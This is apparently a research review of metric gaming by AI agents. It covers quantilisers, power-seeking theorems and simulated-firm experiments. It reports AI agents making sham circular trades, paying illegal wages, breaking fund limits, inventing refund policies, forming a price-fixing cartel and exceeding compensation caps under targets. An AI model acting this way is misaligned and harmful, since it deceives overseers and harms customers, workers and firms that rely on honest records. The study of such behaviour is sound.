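The guarantee is weak when the trusted distribution is a model that has already learned to game its tests. In Thaman's benchmark, DeepSeek's V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6% and its R1-Zero had a rate of 13.9%. Suppose an operator drew ten attempts from each model and kept the highest-scoring one, and exploits always scored highest. The operator would end up with an exploit about 6% of the time from V3 and 78% of the time from R1-Zero. The bound for R1-Zero is 139%, which rules out nothing.

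### When some of the rewards are wrong

Sometimes the score is accurate almost everywhere and badly wrong in a few places. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and produces the maximum reading. A robot that maximises its score would stay in the shower once it discovered this.

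Their alternative agent visits every state of its environment, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays there. They call it a quantilising agent, though it is also a satisficer that picks at random, with every state counting equally. Rewards run from 0 to 1. A fraction *c* of the states have corrupt readings, and in the worst case all of these make the list but have a true reward of zero. Everitt and colleagues assume that good states are plentiful, so that at least a fraction 1 − δ of all states look worth δ or more. The chance of picking a corrupt state is then at most *c*/(1 − δ), and the expected true reward is at least

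$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{c}{1-\delta}\right)$$

A low threshold admits poor states, but raising it leaves fewer states that qualify, and corrupt states make up a larger share of them. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √*c*, where *c* is the fraction of states that are corrupt, which guarantees a true reward of (1 − √*c*)². If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the threshold is about 0.97 and the agent loses at most about 6% of the possible reward, whereas an agent that maximises the score can lose nearly all of it.

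Everitt and colleagues then tested the idea on grids of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1, but its true reward was 0. One, two or four goal tiles gave a reward of 0.9, and every other tile gave 0.1. They compared several agents, including Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method for maximising reward. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps.

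| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

The Q-learning agent stayed on the corrupt tile almost all the time. With four goal tiles, its observed reward was about 0.92, almost the same as the quantilising agents', so nobody could have told them apart from the scores alone. The results also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 0.32 to 0.39 in the four-tile grid, because an agent that picks the wrong tile stays there.

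The formula recommends a threshold of 0.8 for a 25-tile grid, but with one goal tile that threshold did worst. An even choice between the goal tile and the corrupt one would have given a reward of about 0.45, not 0.05. None of the grids satisfied the assumption that good states are plentiful, since at least 20 of the 25 tiles gave a reward of only 0.1. The experiment shows that random choice among good options can help a lot, but it gives much less support to the formula for setting the threshold.

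Randomness alone isn't enough, because many of the options can lead to the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues describe a case in which one action leads to an honest state and many lead to a single corrupt one. An agent that occasionally acts at random will nearly always end up in the corrupt state, whereas their agent chooses between the two states, not among the actions, with equal probability. Whole plans present the same problem. A language model could write hundreds of different programs that all exploit one broken test, and a random pick from the top-scoring programs would still be a version of that exploit. Everitt and colleagues therefore require the plans to earn their reward from different states. They say that the resulting method is for theoretical purposes only, because of the data and computation it needs.

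They also speculate that in the boat race a quantilising agent could give up about 20% of the score and choose from a wide range of winning routes.

### From one agent to a hundred

The quantiliser's guarantee concerns one choice by one agent. Suppose a harmful act has a probability of 0.1% in the trusted distribution. With *q* = 0.1, each agent's probability is at most 1%. If 100 agents choose independently, each at that limit, the probability that at least one of them commits the act is

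$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

With 100 people drawn from the trusted distribution, the group's risk would be about 10%. To keep the risk near that level, a company could run only ten such agents, or it would have to choose a much larger *q* and give up most of the improvement in score.

How much this matters depends on how much damage a single act does. If each sham closure does a little damage, the relevant figure is the expected number, one per hundred agents, which the company may accept. If a single act is enough to delete a database, the relevant figure is the 63% chance that at least one agent does it. If the agents shared a random draw, the probability of any harm would stay at 1%, but all 100 would act together when it occurred.

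Separate guarantees fail more seriously when harm comes from a combination of acts. In Manheim's threshold model, three agents each add 4 to a total that turns harmful above 10. Suppose people in the same roles add 4 on only one day in ten, and otherwise much less. If they choose independently, all three add 4 on one day in a thousand. Three quantilisers with *q* = 0.1 that rank days by their own contributions would each add 4 every day. Harm would then be certain, which is 1,000 times the original risk, even though each agent stayed within its own factor of 10.

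A single quantiliser that chose plans for the whole group would do better here. It would draw from records of what all three people did on the same day, so with *q* = 0.1 the harmful combination would occur at most 1% of the time. This requires both records of teams working together and somebody in charge of all the agents, which competitors in a market don't have.

The same arithmetic applies to one agent that makes 100 independent decisions as to 100 agents that make one each. MIRI reports that Taylor found that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, under an assumption about the independence of costs. It gives a polynomial-time algorithm, so computation is not the main obstacle in that setting. The independence assumption is harder to defend for a group of agents that read each other's work.

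### Whether satisficers still seek power

Some researchers expect capable agents with almost any goal to acquire resources and resist being switched off, because both help with most goals. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, prove a result that casts doubt on whether satisficers are exempt, even though an agent that needs only six tickets would seem to have little use for extra resources.

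They use a simplified game of Pac-Man that can end in three ways: a ghost kills him at once, or he survives to reach either a cherry or an apple. An agent values these outcomes at 10, 5 and 0 in one of six possible orders. A maximiser chooses death in the two orders where death is worth 10, and survives in the other four. A satisficer picks at random among outcomes worth at least 4. Death meets that threshold in four of the six orders, and the satisficer then picks it half the time, so on average it also survives two times out of three.

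The odds are the same because they depend on the number of outcomes on each side, and survival leads to more outcomes than death. Turner and Tadepalli generalise this to any rule that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes, including satisficing. "Seeking power" here means keeping many options open, as Pac-Man does by staying alive. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) went much further and predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world.

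Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the use of such theorems to predict what agents will do. He addresses an earlier theorem that Turner and others proved for maximisers in 2021, but he expects many of his objections to apply to its extensions. The theorem is a count of what would happen if someone shuffled an agent's values among the possible outcomes, but an agent acts on the values it has, and nobody trains agents by shuffling. He also points out that an agent may want to keep its options open without wanting it enough to harm people.

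He illustrates the problem with counting states by replacing the single "shut down" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave, where it might do nothing but count sheep. Dreamland contains more options than the rest of the environment, so by the theorem's logic most agents would enter it. If so, designers could easily make agents harmless. But if a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, the number of states is not a good guide to behaviour.

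The count of 100 ways to reach six tickets has the same weakness. Only five of the 100 were honest, but someone who sorted the options into "honest" and "dishonest" would have counted one of each. Neither count predicts what a trained agent will do. Turner and Tadepalli concede that their results do not prove that people will build power-seeking agents, and do not apply to agents whose choices are insensitive to such changes in their goals. Their theorem is still useful against the claim that a threshold alone makes an agent safe. It is less informative about quantilisers, whose choices depend on γ as well as on expected utility. If γ gives power-seeking actions a very low probability, shuffling the goals will not raise that probability by more than the usual factor of 1/*q*.

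### How a satisficer can turn into a maximiser

Another objection is that a satisficer might build or employ a maximiser, since maximising is an effective way to reach a threshold. MIRI replies that a quantiliser can avoid this if delegating to a maximiser is very unlikely under γ, its trusted distribution. This reply suits a lone agent better than a planner with workers, because a planner's γ will contain plenty of delegation, and an instruction to "close as many tickets as you can" would look ordinary. The designers would have to make γ distinguish between instructions that set a limit and those that don't.

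A satisficer can also turn into a maximiser if it tries to make sure of reaching its threshold. Suppose customers reopen each closed ticket with probability 10%, and the agent needs six to stay closed. Its chance of success is 53% with six closures, 96% with eight and 99.8% with ten. An agent that maximises this chance will spend all ten units on tickets, so the true value is zero, as it was for the ordinary maximiser. A second threshold, on the chance of success, fixes the problem here. If the agent accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance, it can stop at eight closures and produce a true value of 8.

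### Choosing the threshold and the trusted distribution

The best target on the support desk is 5, but to find it a manager would need to know the true value of each mix of work, which the company doesn't measure. Setting the target slightly too high does little harm if the agents use their spare time well, but each further increase does more harm than the last. A cautious manager would therefore start low and watch what the agents do with their spare time.

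A single target may not suit every agent. A commenter on *When to use quantilization* considers teachers whose pay depends on whether their pupils' scores pass a cutoff. Good teachers who care about learning can pass without teaching to the test, but weak teachers still have a reason to do it. The same could happen among AI agents. If a weaker model needs two units of effort for each real ticket, it cannot reach six without at least two shams, while a stronger model reaches six easily. The reply to the commenter was that this argument does not limit the total amount of gaming, because all the teachers might exploit the test as far as they can.

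The difficult part of designing a quantiliser is choosing γ, the trusted distribution it samples from. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to drawing from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten one. A random pick is probably safe even if nobody can vouch for any particular apple. But the paper asks where trusted distributions come from and how anyone would estimate their expected harm. It also warns that designers who accept more and more risk will see performance improve until the agent fails, possibly without warning. Records of human work are an obvious source for γ, but they describe what people did with human speed and access. They may contain no examples of what happens when an agent can close thousands of tickets in an hour.

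The guarantee also assumes that hidden effects can only be harmful. *When to use quantilization* considers the alternatives. If hidden losses are bounded, maximising may give the better guarantee. If hidden gains and losses are both unbounded, only direct imitation of the trusted distribution has a guarantee. Between these cases, quantilising is useful when some fairly common actions score much better than average. Whether important tasks meet this condition is an empirical question, which the post leaves open.

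## What AI agents do when given hard targets

An agent on the support desk with a target of twelve tickets had no honest way to succeed. Researchers have put language models in similar positions as recruiters, fund managers, customer-service staff and managers of simulated coffee roasters. In other simulations, agents ran vending machines with no target, only an instruction to make as much profit as possible. These simulations are a useful baseline because a hard target matters less if agents behave badly without one.

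### Profit without a target

Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School worked with Andon Labs, an AI safety company, to test 20 commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek v3.2 and GPT-5.1. Each model ran a simulated vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500 and a few snacks. It had to find suppliers, negotiate, set prices and answer complaints. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble*, the researchers told the agents to maximise profit and neither encouraged nor prohibited illegal or unethical conduct.

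Some agents refused refunds by calling defects normal product variation, and some invented company policies to avoid processing returns. The agents also paid for the text they generated, so thinking cost them money. Soltes describes logs in which agents went from weighing refund requests carefully to dismissing most of them, often without review. Unlike the agent in Wang and Huang's theory, these agents had a reason to save effort, and they did so at the customers' expense.

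In some runs, four agents shared a market and could email each other. Three of them formed a price-fixing cartel and named it the Bay Street Triumvirate. The cartel broke up when one member caught another undercutting the agreed prices. Each agent's score was its own profit, which gave it a reason to join the cartel and then to cheat on it.

The Harvard Gazette doesn't report how often this behaviour occurred, and the working paper is still under peer review. But a few clear cases are enough to show that agents will sometimes game a measure when nobody has set them a target.

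### Coffee roasters under threat of replacement

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market of six firms: two coffee farmers, two roasters and two retailers. A separate agent ran each firm and could message, buy from or sell to any other. In the main runs, the agents had to maximise net income (revenue minus costs) over 90 days. Eight models took turns running one of the roasters, three times each, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the other five firms. The researchers observed no misconduct, and none of the eight models traded with or messaged the rival roaster.

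The researchers then gave both roasters a target for a 30-day run, either $20,000 of revenue or $8,000 of net income. No model had reached either figure in 30 days as a roaster in this market. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which ran the first roaster in all the target experiments, had averaged $3,046 of income without a target. The researchers told the agents that the board had set the target and would replace an agent that missed it, that no other metric counted, and that how to reach the target was "fully your decision".

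Under the revenue target, Astra looked for a partner in a *circular trade*, in which two firms sell each other similar goods so that both can record a sale. When a second Astra agent ran the rival roaster, each sold the other 30 kg of roasted coffee at $1,000 per kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Each booked $30,000 of revenue and ended with as much coffee as it started with. They gave each other 90 days to pay, so neither needed cash before the run ended.

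The table shows how many runs out of three included a circular trade at an inflated price. Sugiura and colleagues counted a price as inflated if it was more than 1.5 times the most that consumers would pay.

| Model running the rival roaster | Revenue target | Income target, stock kept at purchase price | Income target, stock revalued at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
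| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sonnet had the same target and faced the same threat. Astra proposed a swap to it on the first day, and Sonnet declined because the revenue would have "no real economic substance". A circular trade takes two firms, so Sonnet's refusal was enough to prevent it, though Astra was still willing. Astra made similar offers to the other models, and most accepted. The experiment doesn't show which of the other models would have proposed a swap themselves, because only Astra played the first roaster.

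The agents gamed the income target more subtly. Two Astra agents each sold the other a kilogram of unroasted coffee for $12,000, though it had cost about $7. Each recorded nearly all of that as profit and kept the kilogram it had bought on its books as a $12,000 asset. On days 14 and 15, one roaster turned down orders from both retailers because roasting would have used up the $12,000 kilogram first and turned its price into an expense.

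Both swaps exceeded their targets by 50%. Astra described the extra revenue as a buffer in case deliveries fell short, and it could have asked for a far higher price. This looks more like an agent making sure it meets a target than one maximising revenue.

### Fixing the accounts and forbidding the trades

The last column of the table comes from runs that ended with the simulation revaluing each firm's stock at recent market prices, so a kilogram bought for $12,000 would have lost nearly all its book value. The number of runs with inflated trades fell from six of twelve to one.

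The two Astra agents then found a way to influence the revaluation. They stopped selling specialty coffee to retailers before the end of the run and sold their specialty stock to each other at the highest price the revaluation allowed. Each sale produced a paper profit without a later write-down. The price was too low to count as inflated, so the single run in the table understates how much gaming remained.

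In a small test, adding a sentence to the agents' instructions worked better than accounting measures. Sugiura and colleagues added the sentence to the revenue-target instructions. In one version, they warned that an external auditor would review every transaction and report any that was not at a market price. In the other, they described booking revenue without economic substance as fraud and prohibited it. Two Astra agents ran the roasters in each case.

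| Instructions | Runs with an inflated trade | Average revenue | Average net income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue target | 3 of 3 | $34,514 | $187 |
| With audit warning | 0 of 3 | $17,252 | −$2,065 |
| With prohibition | 0 of 3 | $17,394 | −$3,896 |

The agents now pursued revenue by selling real coffee below cost, and on average they still fell short of $20,000. Sugiura and colleagues call this legitimate, and it deceives nobody. But selling below cost is still metric gaming if the company wants profit, and it lost the company more money than the sham trades did. This comparison, like the one for the support desk, leaves out the harm to people who rely on false records.

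With only three runs per condition, a trade that happens in half of all runs would fail to appear one time in eight. The added sentences probably had a large effect, but three runs are too few to show that they prevent such trades altogether.

### A target below the legal wage

Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, used a stronger control. Their agents worked alone through 30 periods and remembered earlier ones. In one task, an agent set wages in a city where the legal minimum was 2,320 yuan a month, and it had a target for labour costs. The researchers tightened the target every ten periods, and for the last ten it was 2,200 yuan, which no legal wage could meet. A matched control agent kept the first target throughout.

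In a second task, an agent managed an investment fund under a rising target for returns and a limit on how much of the fund it could put into one risky asset. In both tasks, every agent complied for the first ten periods, and every control agent complied for all thirty. The table shows how often the other agents later broke the rules, as a percentage of the decisions they carried out. Its last column comes from a separate set of one-off decisions, in which a user explicitly asked for an illegal wage.

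| Model | Fund, periods 11–20 | Fund, periods 21–30 | Wages, periods 21–30 | Explicit request for an illegal wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 44 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100 | 96.7 | 66.7 | 96 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 20 | 45 | 0 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 93.3 | 46.7 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 90 | 76.7 | 70 | 82 |
| Qwen3-Max | 100 | 60 | 100 | 98 |
| GLM-5 | 90 | 100 | 0 | 57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 100 | 100 | 66.7 | 100 |

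Five of the eight models paid wages below the legal minimum in the final phase. None had done so in periods 11 to 20, when the target was already tighter than at the start. Ling and colleagues don't give the target for those periods, but they say it came into conflict with the legal minimum in the final phase. This fits the idea that agents break rules when they can no longer reach the target honestly, not simply because the target has changed.

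In the fund task, seven models went from no violations to a violation rate of 90% or more within a single phase. Ling and colleagues warn that a monitor watching for a gradual rise would detect the change only after it had happened. They acknowledge that the suddenness is partly due to the experiment's design. The target jumped every ten periods, so the same excessive target applied to every decision in a phase. Raising the target gradually might have produced a gradual decline in compliance.

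GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 never paid an illegal wage in the 30-period runs, but both broke the fund's limit in nearly every decision once the target was high enough, so the results also don't divide the models into honest and dishonest ones.

The last column of the table suggests that some models did not treat a labour-cost target of 2,200 yuan as equivalent to a request to break the law. Gemini-2.5-Flash paid illegal wages in 80% of the one-off decisions when a user asked for them, but never did so to meet a target. For Qwen3-Max, the two rates were almost the same, so the target may have been equivalent to a request for that model. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tests used different prompts and the percentages leave out cases where the agent took no action. GLM-5 took no action in 71% of the cases where a user asked for an illegal wage.

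In the one-off fund decisions, all eight models refused every time a user explicitly asked them to break the fund's limit. When they were given only a return to pursue, two of them broke the limit in more than 90% of decisions and two more did so in over 30%. All eight would therefore have passed a screening test that only checks whether agents refuse bad requests.

### How permitted payments add up to a breach

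The coffee swaps required two agents to agree on a scheme. A group of agents can also break a rule without any agreement, when each agent stays within its own limit but their combined total exceeds what the rule allows.

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested this with a simulated customer-service department. One customer contacted the department five times over twelve simulated days. A different agent handled each contact, in the roles of support, retention, billing, service recovery and escalation. Another language model played the customer, who asked for compensation and did not mention earlier payments.

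Each agent could pay the customer once and approve up to $20 alone. Anything larger went to a finance agent. A staff handbook also capped total compensation at $40 per customer per quarter, but the software didn't enforce that cap.

If *n* agents each have a limit of *ℓ*, their separate limits guarantee a shared cap *C* only when

$$n\ell \le C$$

In this department, 5 × $20 is $100, so the separate limits allowed two and a half times the cap. The company could have lowered each limit to $8. But a payment raised the customer's satisfaction score only if it reached a threshold of $10 to $15, depending on the problem, so an agent limited to $8 could never have made a payment that helped. A better rule would make each agent's limit depend on what the others have already paid:

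$$p_k \le \min\left(20,\; 40 - \sum_{j<k} p_j\right)$$

Here *p*<sub>k</sub> is the *k*-th payment, and the sum covers all earlier payments. This rule keeps the total at or below $40 and still lets two agents pay the full $20 each, but it works only if something tracks the total and blocks any payment that would break the rule.

Ma and colleagues ran ten models six times each. Total compensation exceeded the $40 cap in 48 of the 60 episodes. In 47 of these, every payment was within the $20 limit. Two payments of $20 make exactly $40, so at least three agents must have paid in each of the 47. Every model exceeded the cap, at rates ranging from a third of its episodes to all of them.

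Some of the breaches probably happened because agents didn't know how much had already been paid. They could look up past payments, but a check took six simulated minutes and most agents had only six to ten minutes to finish. The software also blocked agents from passing on the customer's compensation history when they handed over a case. But this doesn't explain every breach. In one episode, the first three payments were $15, $20 and $5, which used up the cap exactly. The billing agent looked up the total and paid another $10. The service-recovery agent then saw that the total was $50 and paid $15 more.

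Manheim traced group failures to agents with inaccurate beliefs about what the others were doing. The billing agent knew what the others were doing but had a reason to ignore it. The company judged some of the roles by a satisfaction score, and a large enough payment raised that score by two points, while paying nothing lowered it by one. After Ma and colleagues had an automated system repair the workflow's controls, none of 20 new episodes with one model went over the cap.

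The test provides much less evidence about the effect of pressure. Half the episodes used mild pressure and half used strong pressure, which combined a tougher prompt, a dashboard that displayed consequences, and warnings from a manager. Breaches through individually permitted payments occurred in 21 of 30 episodes under mild pressure and 26 of 30 under strong pressure, a difference of 16.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 30). Under strong pressure, the agents also made larger payments and checked the payment history less often.

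This contrast is weak because the mild condition had the same time limits, the same reward for paying and the same persistent customer. Without a condition that removed these incentives, nobody can tell how much of the 70% rate under mild pressure came from the scores and how much from the agents' tendency to give money to anyone who asks.

### Separating target, threat, permission and maximisation

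The four sets of experiments put agents under different combinations of pressure.

| Study | What the agents pursued | Could honest work achieve it? | Threat | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard Gazette | The highest possible profit | No fixed level to reach | None reported | None reported |
| Sugiura and colleagues | $20,000 revenue or $8,000 income | No model had done so | Replacement | Highest possible income, no target |
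| Ling and colleagues | Lower wages or higher returns, in steps | Not after the target passed the legal limit | None reported | Same task, target held at its first level |
| Ma and colleagues | Satisfaction and speed | Agents met 7.3% of their time limits | Warnings, under strong pressure | Mild pressure |

Ling and colleagues provide the best evidence for the effect of an unreachable target, because they changed the target and kept the rest of the task the same. However, the agents that broke the rules had an impossible target and also remembered easier ones, so it is unclear how an agent that started with a target of 2,200 yuan would behave. It might refuse the target as obviously unlawful, or it might break the law from the first day.

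Nobody has isolated the effect of a threat. In the coffee market, the threat always came with the target and the permissive wording, and in the customer-service department, the manager's warnings came with two other changes. A threat doesn't seem necessary for misbehavior, since the vending agents misbehaved without any reported one. It isn't sufficient either, since Sonnet refused the swap under threat, and the Astra agents gave up their inflated trades after a single added sentence, although the threat remained.

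That added sentence is also the best available evidence about the effect of permission. The instructions still left the method to the agent, so the prohibition overrode the permissive wording. Sugiura and colleagues did not test deleting the permissive wording without adding a prohibition, which would be informative. The vending agents were neither permitted nor forbidden to cheat customers and still did so, which suggests that agents can cheat without being given permission.

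Whether Astra gamed the measure depends on what the board wants. If the board cares only about revenue, as the instructions seem to imply, the sham sales gave it what it wanted. But the instructions describe how the board will judge the agents rather than what it wants, and a company that sets a revenue target normally wants customers to buy its coffee. Unlike Sonnet, Astra treated the evaluation as the whole task.

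The coffee agents behaved well when they had to maximise income and badly when they had a target, but the target may not explain the difference. The main 90-day runs used the better accounting, with stock revalued at the end, so an inflated swap would have gained the agents very little. The agents may have behaved well in those runs only because the measure was harder to game.

The fairest comparison with the main runs is the condition that combined an income target, revalued stock and Sonnet as the rival. Neither had any inflated trades. Sugiura and colleagues never asked agents to maximise income under the weaker accounting, where a maximiser would have had at least as much to gain from a swap as an agent with a target. They also never paired two Astra agents without giving them a target, so agents in the main runs lacked a willing partner as well as a strong motive.

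The vending agents had more opportunities for misconduct than the coffee roasters, because they had customers who wanted refunds while the roasters sold only to other firms. They may have behaved worse because of those opportunities, because they were different models, or because of how the researchers looked for misconduct. The results are compatible with a simple explanation: an agent games its measure when gaming scores better than honest work and the agent does not regard the method as forbidden. The first condition always holds when the target is unreachable, but when an agent is told to maximise a measure, it holds only if the measure has a fault that the agent can exploit for a higher score.

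### From simulated firms to deployed agents

The rates in these experiments, including the 78% of episodes with a breach through permitted payments, describe the department Ma and colleagues designed and may not hold in real companies. They deliberately made a breach possible and tempting, with a customer who hid past payments and a cap that nothing enforced. A real department might have a better ledger, or customers who rarely ask for compensation.

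The simulated accounts were also simpler than real ones. The coffee market recorded every delivered sale as revenue, while real accounting standards might not count a swap with no economic substance. Sugiura and colleagues therefore suggest treating the inflated figures as evidence of what the agents attempted, not of what an auditor would accept. Each roaster also had only one rival to approach, so a single refusal ended the scheme. In a larger market, an agent could keep asking until another firm agreed.

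The coffee agents' behavior is also hard to interpret because their instructions told them that they were running a business in a simulation, and nobody outside it could lose money. Some agents might treat accounting fraud in a simulation as a clever move in a game but avoid it in a real company. Others might behave better in a simulation because they suspect that somebody is testing them. We can't tell from the results which effect is larger, although Sonnet's refusal shows that the setting did not make every model careless.

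Comparisons within a study generalize better than the rates it reports. When the same model in the same market stops making sham trades after one added sentence, the simplified accounting cannot explain the change, because it applied to both versions. The same reasoning applies to the agents that obeyed the wage law under one target and broke it under another. These comparisons show that current models can find profitable flaws in a measure without help, and that ordinary business instructions can be enough to make some of them do so.

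The vulnerability to small changes in wording is a particular concern for deployed agents. A manager may not think to prohibit an AI agent from committing accounting fraud, because no human employee would need to be told that it is wrong. The original instructions in the coffee experiment did not prohibit such fraud either, and the two Astra agents carried out the trades in all three runs.

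## Team scores versus per-agent scores

Each coffee roaster had a target for its own firm, so neither had a reason to care how the other did. A company that runs several agents can likewise score each one separately, or it can give the whole group one score. This choice affects how the agents treat each other, how hard they work and how much they gain from gaming the measure.

### When one agent's gain is another's loss

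Suppose an agent on the support desk has a difficult ticket. If it passes the ticket to a colleague, it has time to close one more easy ticket, but the colleague closes two fewer. The table compares this with two other options.

| Action | Own count | Colleague's count | Team count | Own minus colleague's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on a hard ticket | +1 | −2 | −1 | +3 |
| Write a note that saves the colleague time | −1 | +3 | +2 | −4 |
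| Make a sham closure in spare time | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |

A per-agent score rewards passing the ticket on and penalises writing the note, while a team score does the opposite. The last column shows a score that compares colleagues, which a manager might use to allow for luck that affects everybody, such as a quiet day. This score makes passing the ticket on even more attractive than a per-agent score does.

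All of these scores reward the sham closure. A team score corrects for an agent's effects on its colleagues only if those effects appear in the count. If the customer with the hard ticket waits an extra day, none of the scores will change.

### Moral hazard in teams

A team score can also weaken the incentive to work. Holmström analysed this problem in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). Economists speak of moral hazard when people choose how hard to work, nobody else can observe their effort, and others bear some of the consequences.

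Suppose each agent chooses an amount of honest effort *e* and an amount of gaming *g*. Together these cost the agent *e*²/2 + *g*²/2 and add *e* + *g* to the score. An agent scored alone maximises

$$e + g - \frac{e^2}{2} - \frac{g^2}{2}$$

An extra unit of honest effort earns 1 and costs *e*, so the agent keeps adding effort until *e* = 1. The same reasoning gives *g* = 1. Now suppose *n* agents split the team's score equally. Each maximises

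$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(e_j + g_j) - \frac{e_i^2}{2} - \frac{g_i^2}{2}$$

An extra unit of effort is as burdensome to the agent as before, but it earns the agent only 1/*n* because the rest goes to colleagues. Each agent therefore chooses *e* = *g* = 1/*n*. Because of this free-riding, five agents who share a score do only as much honest work in total as one agent who keeps its whole score.

| Five agents | *e* for each | *g* for each | Total honest work | Total gaming |
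|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each keeps its own score | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| They split the team score | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

Sharing a score reduces honest work and gaming by the same proportion, so half of the score still comes from gaming. Whether the company benefits depends on how much damage the gaming does. If a unit of gaming undoes half a unit of honest work, the team is worth 2.5 with separate scores and 0.5 with a shared one. If it undoes two units, the team is worth −5 with separate scores and −1 with a shared one, so the company is better off when the agents do less of both.

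The ratio stays the same because effort is subtracted from the agent's payoff in the same form for both activities. Suppose instead that an agent must first put in effort worth 0.1 to find an exploit. An agent scored alone would still game the metric, because it gains 0.5 from gaming before that initial effort is subtracted. An agent that receives a fifth of the team score gains only 0.02, so it would not. Sharing would therefore discourage gaming more than work. The reverse would be true if honest work took more initial effort, for instance because the agent had to read a long case history first.

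Holmström's argument goes beyond equal shares. Border, in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of teaching notes on the problem, writes the assumption behind it as

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(x) = x$$

where *x* is the team's output and *s*<sub>i</sub> is the part that goes to member *i*. The members divide exactly what they produce. For every member to work as hard as someone who works alone, each must receive the full value of any extra unit. With five members, the team would have to pay out five for every additional one it earned, which the equation rules out. Holmström concluded that a team needs a *principal*, somebody outside it who can pay out more or less than the team produces. A principal could, for example, pay the members only if their output reaches a target.

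This remedy for free-riding does nothing to prevent gaming. Suppose a principal sets five agents a target score of 5. If they could only work honestly, each would need *e* = 1. Because they can also game the score, each will choose *e* = *g* = 0.5, which halves their cost.

Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, showed that Holmström's solution does not generally work when team members dislike risk. He also analysed a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member when output is low. Risk aversion matters less for AI agents, since standard reinforcement learning maximises the average reward regardless of how much the reward varies.

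### When effort costs an agent nothing

Two of the assumptions that produce free-riding often fail for AI agents. One is that the members have to divide a fixed amount. A training reward is a number, not money, so a designer can give each of the five agents the full team score. Each agent then earns 1 again for an extra unit of honest effort, and the model predicts *e* = *g* = 1, as with separate scores, so free-riding disappears but gaming returns to its full level.

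The other assumption is that agents prefer to exert less effort. An agent that has ten units of effort and doesn't mind using them will use all ten, whatever share of the score it receives. If it gets a fifth of the team's count, 20 sham closures give it 4 points and five real ones give it 1, so it still prefers the sham closures.

Common training methods remove the effect of the share in another way. *Group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO, has a model attempt the same task several times, then subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the spread of the rewards. Dividing every reward by five also divides the spread by five, so the model learns almost exactly the same thing.

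Some agents do have a reason to limit their effort. The vending-machine agents paid for the text they generated, and they thought less and less about refunds. Designers may also penalise long answers during training or set time limits. A small share of a team score might make such agents work less, as it would with people, but the designers would have created that incentive.

### Working out who earned the score

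Even without any dislike of work, AI agents can do too little under a team score, because variation in their teammates' results hides the effect of their own improvements. Suppose two agents train together on the support desk and receive their combined count. The first agent's closures typically vary by about five from day to day. The second tries a change that closes one more ticket a day. It would need about 200 days with the change and 200 without it to detect the improvement with reasonable confidence.

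When two agents share a team score, training can reinforce whatever the second agent did when the first performed well, even if the second did nothing. The second agent's exploration may also interfere with the first and lower the score, so training discourages it from acting. Researchers call this the *lazy agent* problem.

The main remedies are all methods of *credit assignment*. Researchers had developed them by 2018, as Zhang, Li and colleagues recount in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025).

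One family of methods, *value decomposition*, learns a separate value for each agent's actions. In its simplest form, the team's value is the sum of these:

$$Q_{\text{team}} = Q_1 + Q_2 + \dots + Q_n$$

One method fits an equation to many shared results, splitting the team's total score into a term for each agent. Each agent can then improve its own term. A later version allows more complicated combinations of the terms, as long as raising one agent's term never lowers the total. Both versions work poorly when the value of one agent's action depends heavily on what the others do.

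*Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients*, or COMA, trains a second model, called a critic, to predict the team's score. To credit an agent's action, COMA takes the predicted score and subtracts the average prediction over the actions the agent might have taken instead, with everyone else's actions unchanged. If the critic predicts 12 tickets for an action and an average of 10 across the agent's usual choices, the action gets a credit of 2.

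The *difference reward* uses a fixed alternative:

$$D_i = G(z) - G(z_{-i}, c_i)$$

Here *G* is the team score, *z* is what all the agents did, *z*<sub>−i</sub> is what every agent except agent *i* did, and *c*<sub>i</sub> is a default action for agent *i*, such as doing nothing. Because the second term does not depend on agent *i*'s choice, anything the agent does to raise *D*<sub>i</sub> raises the team score by the same amount. Variation in the other agents' performance mostly cancels out of *D*<sub>i</sub>.

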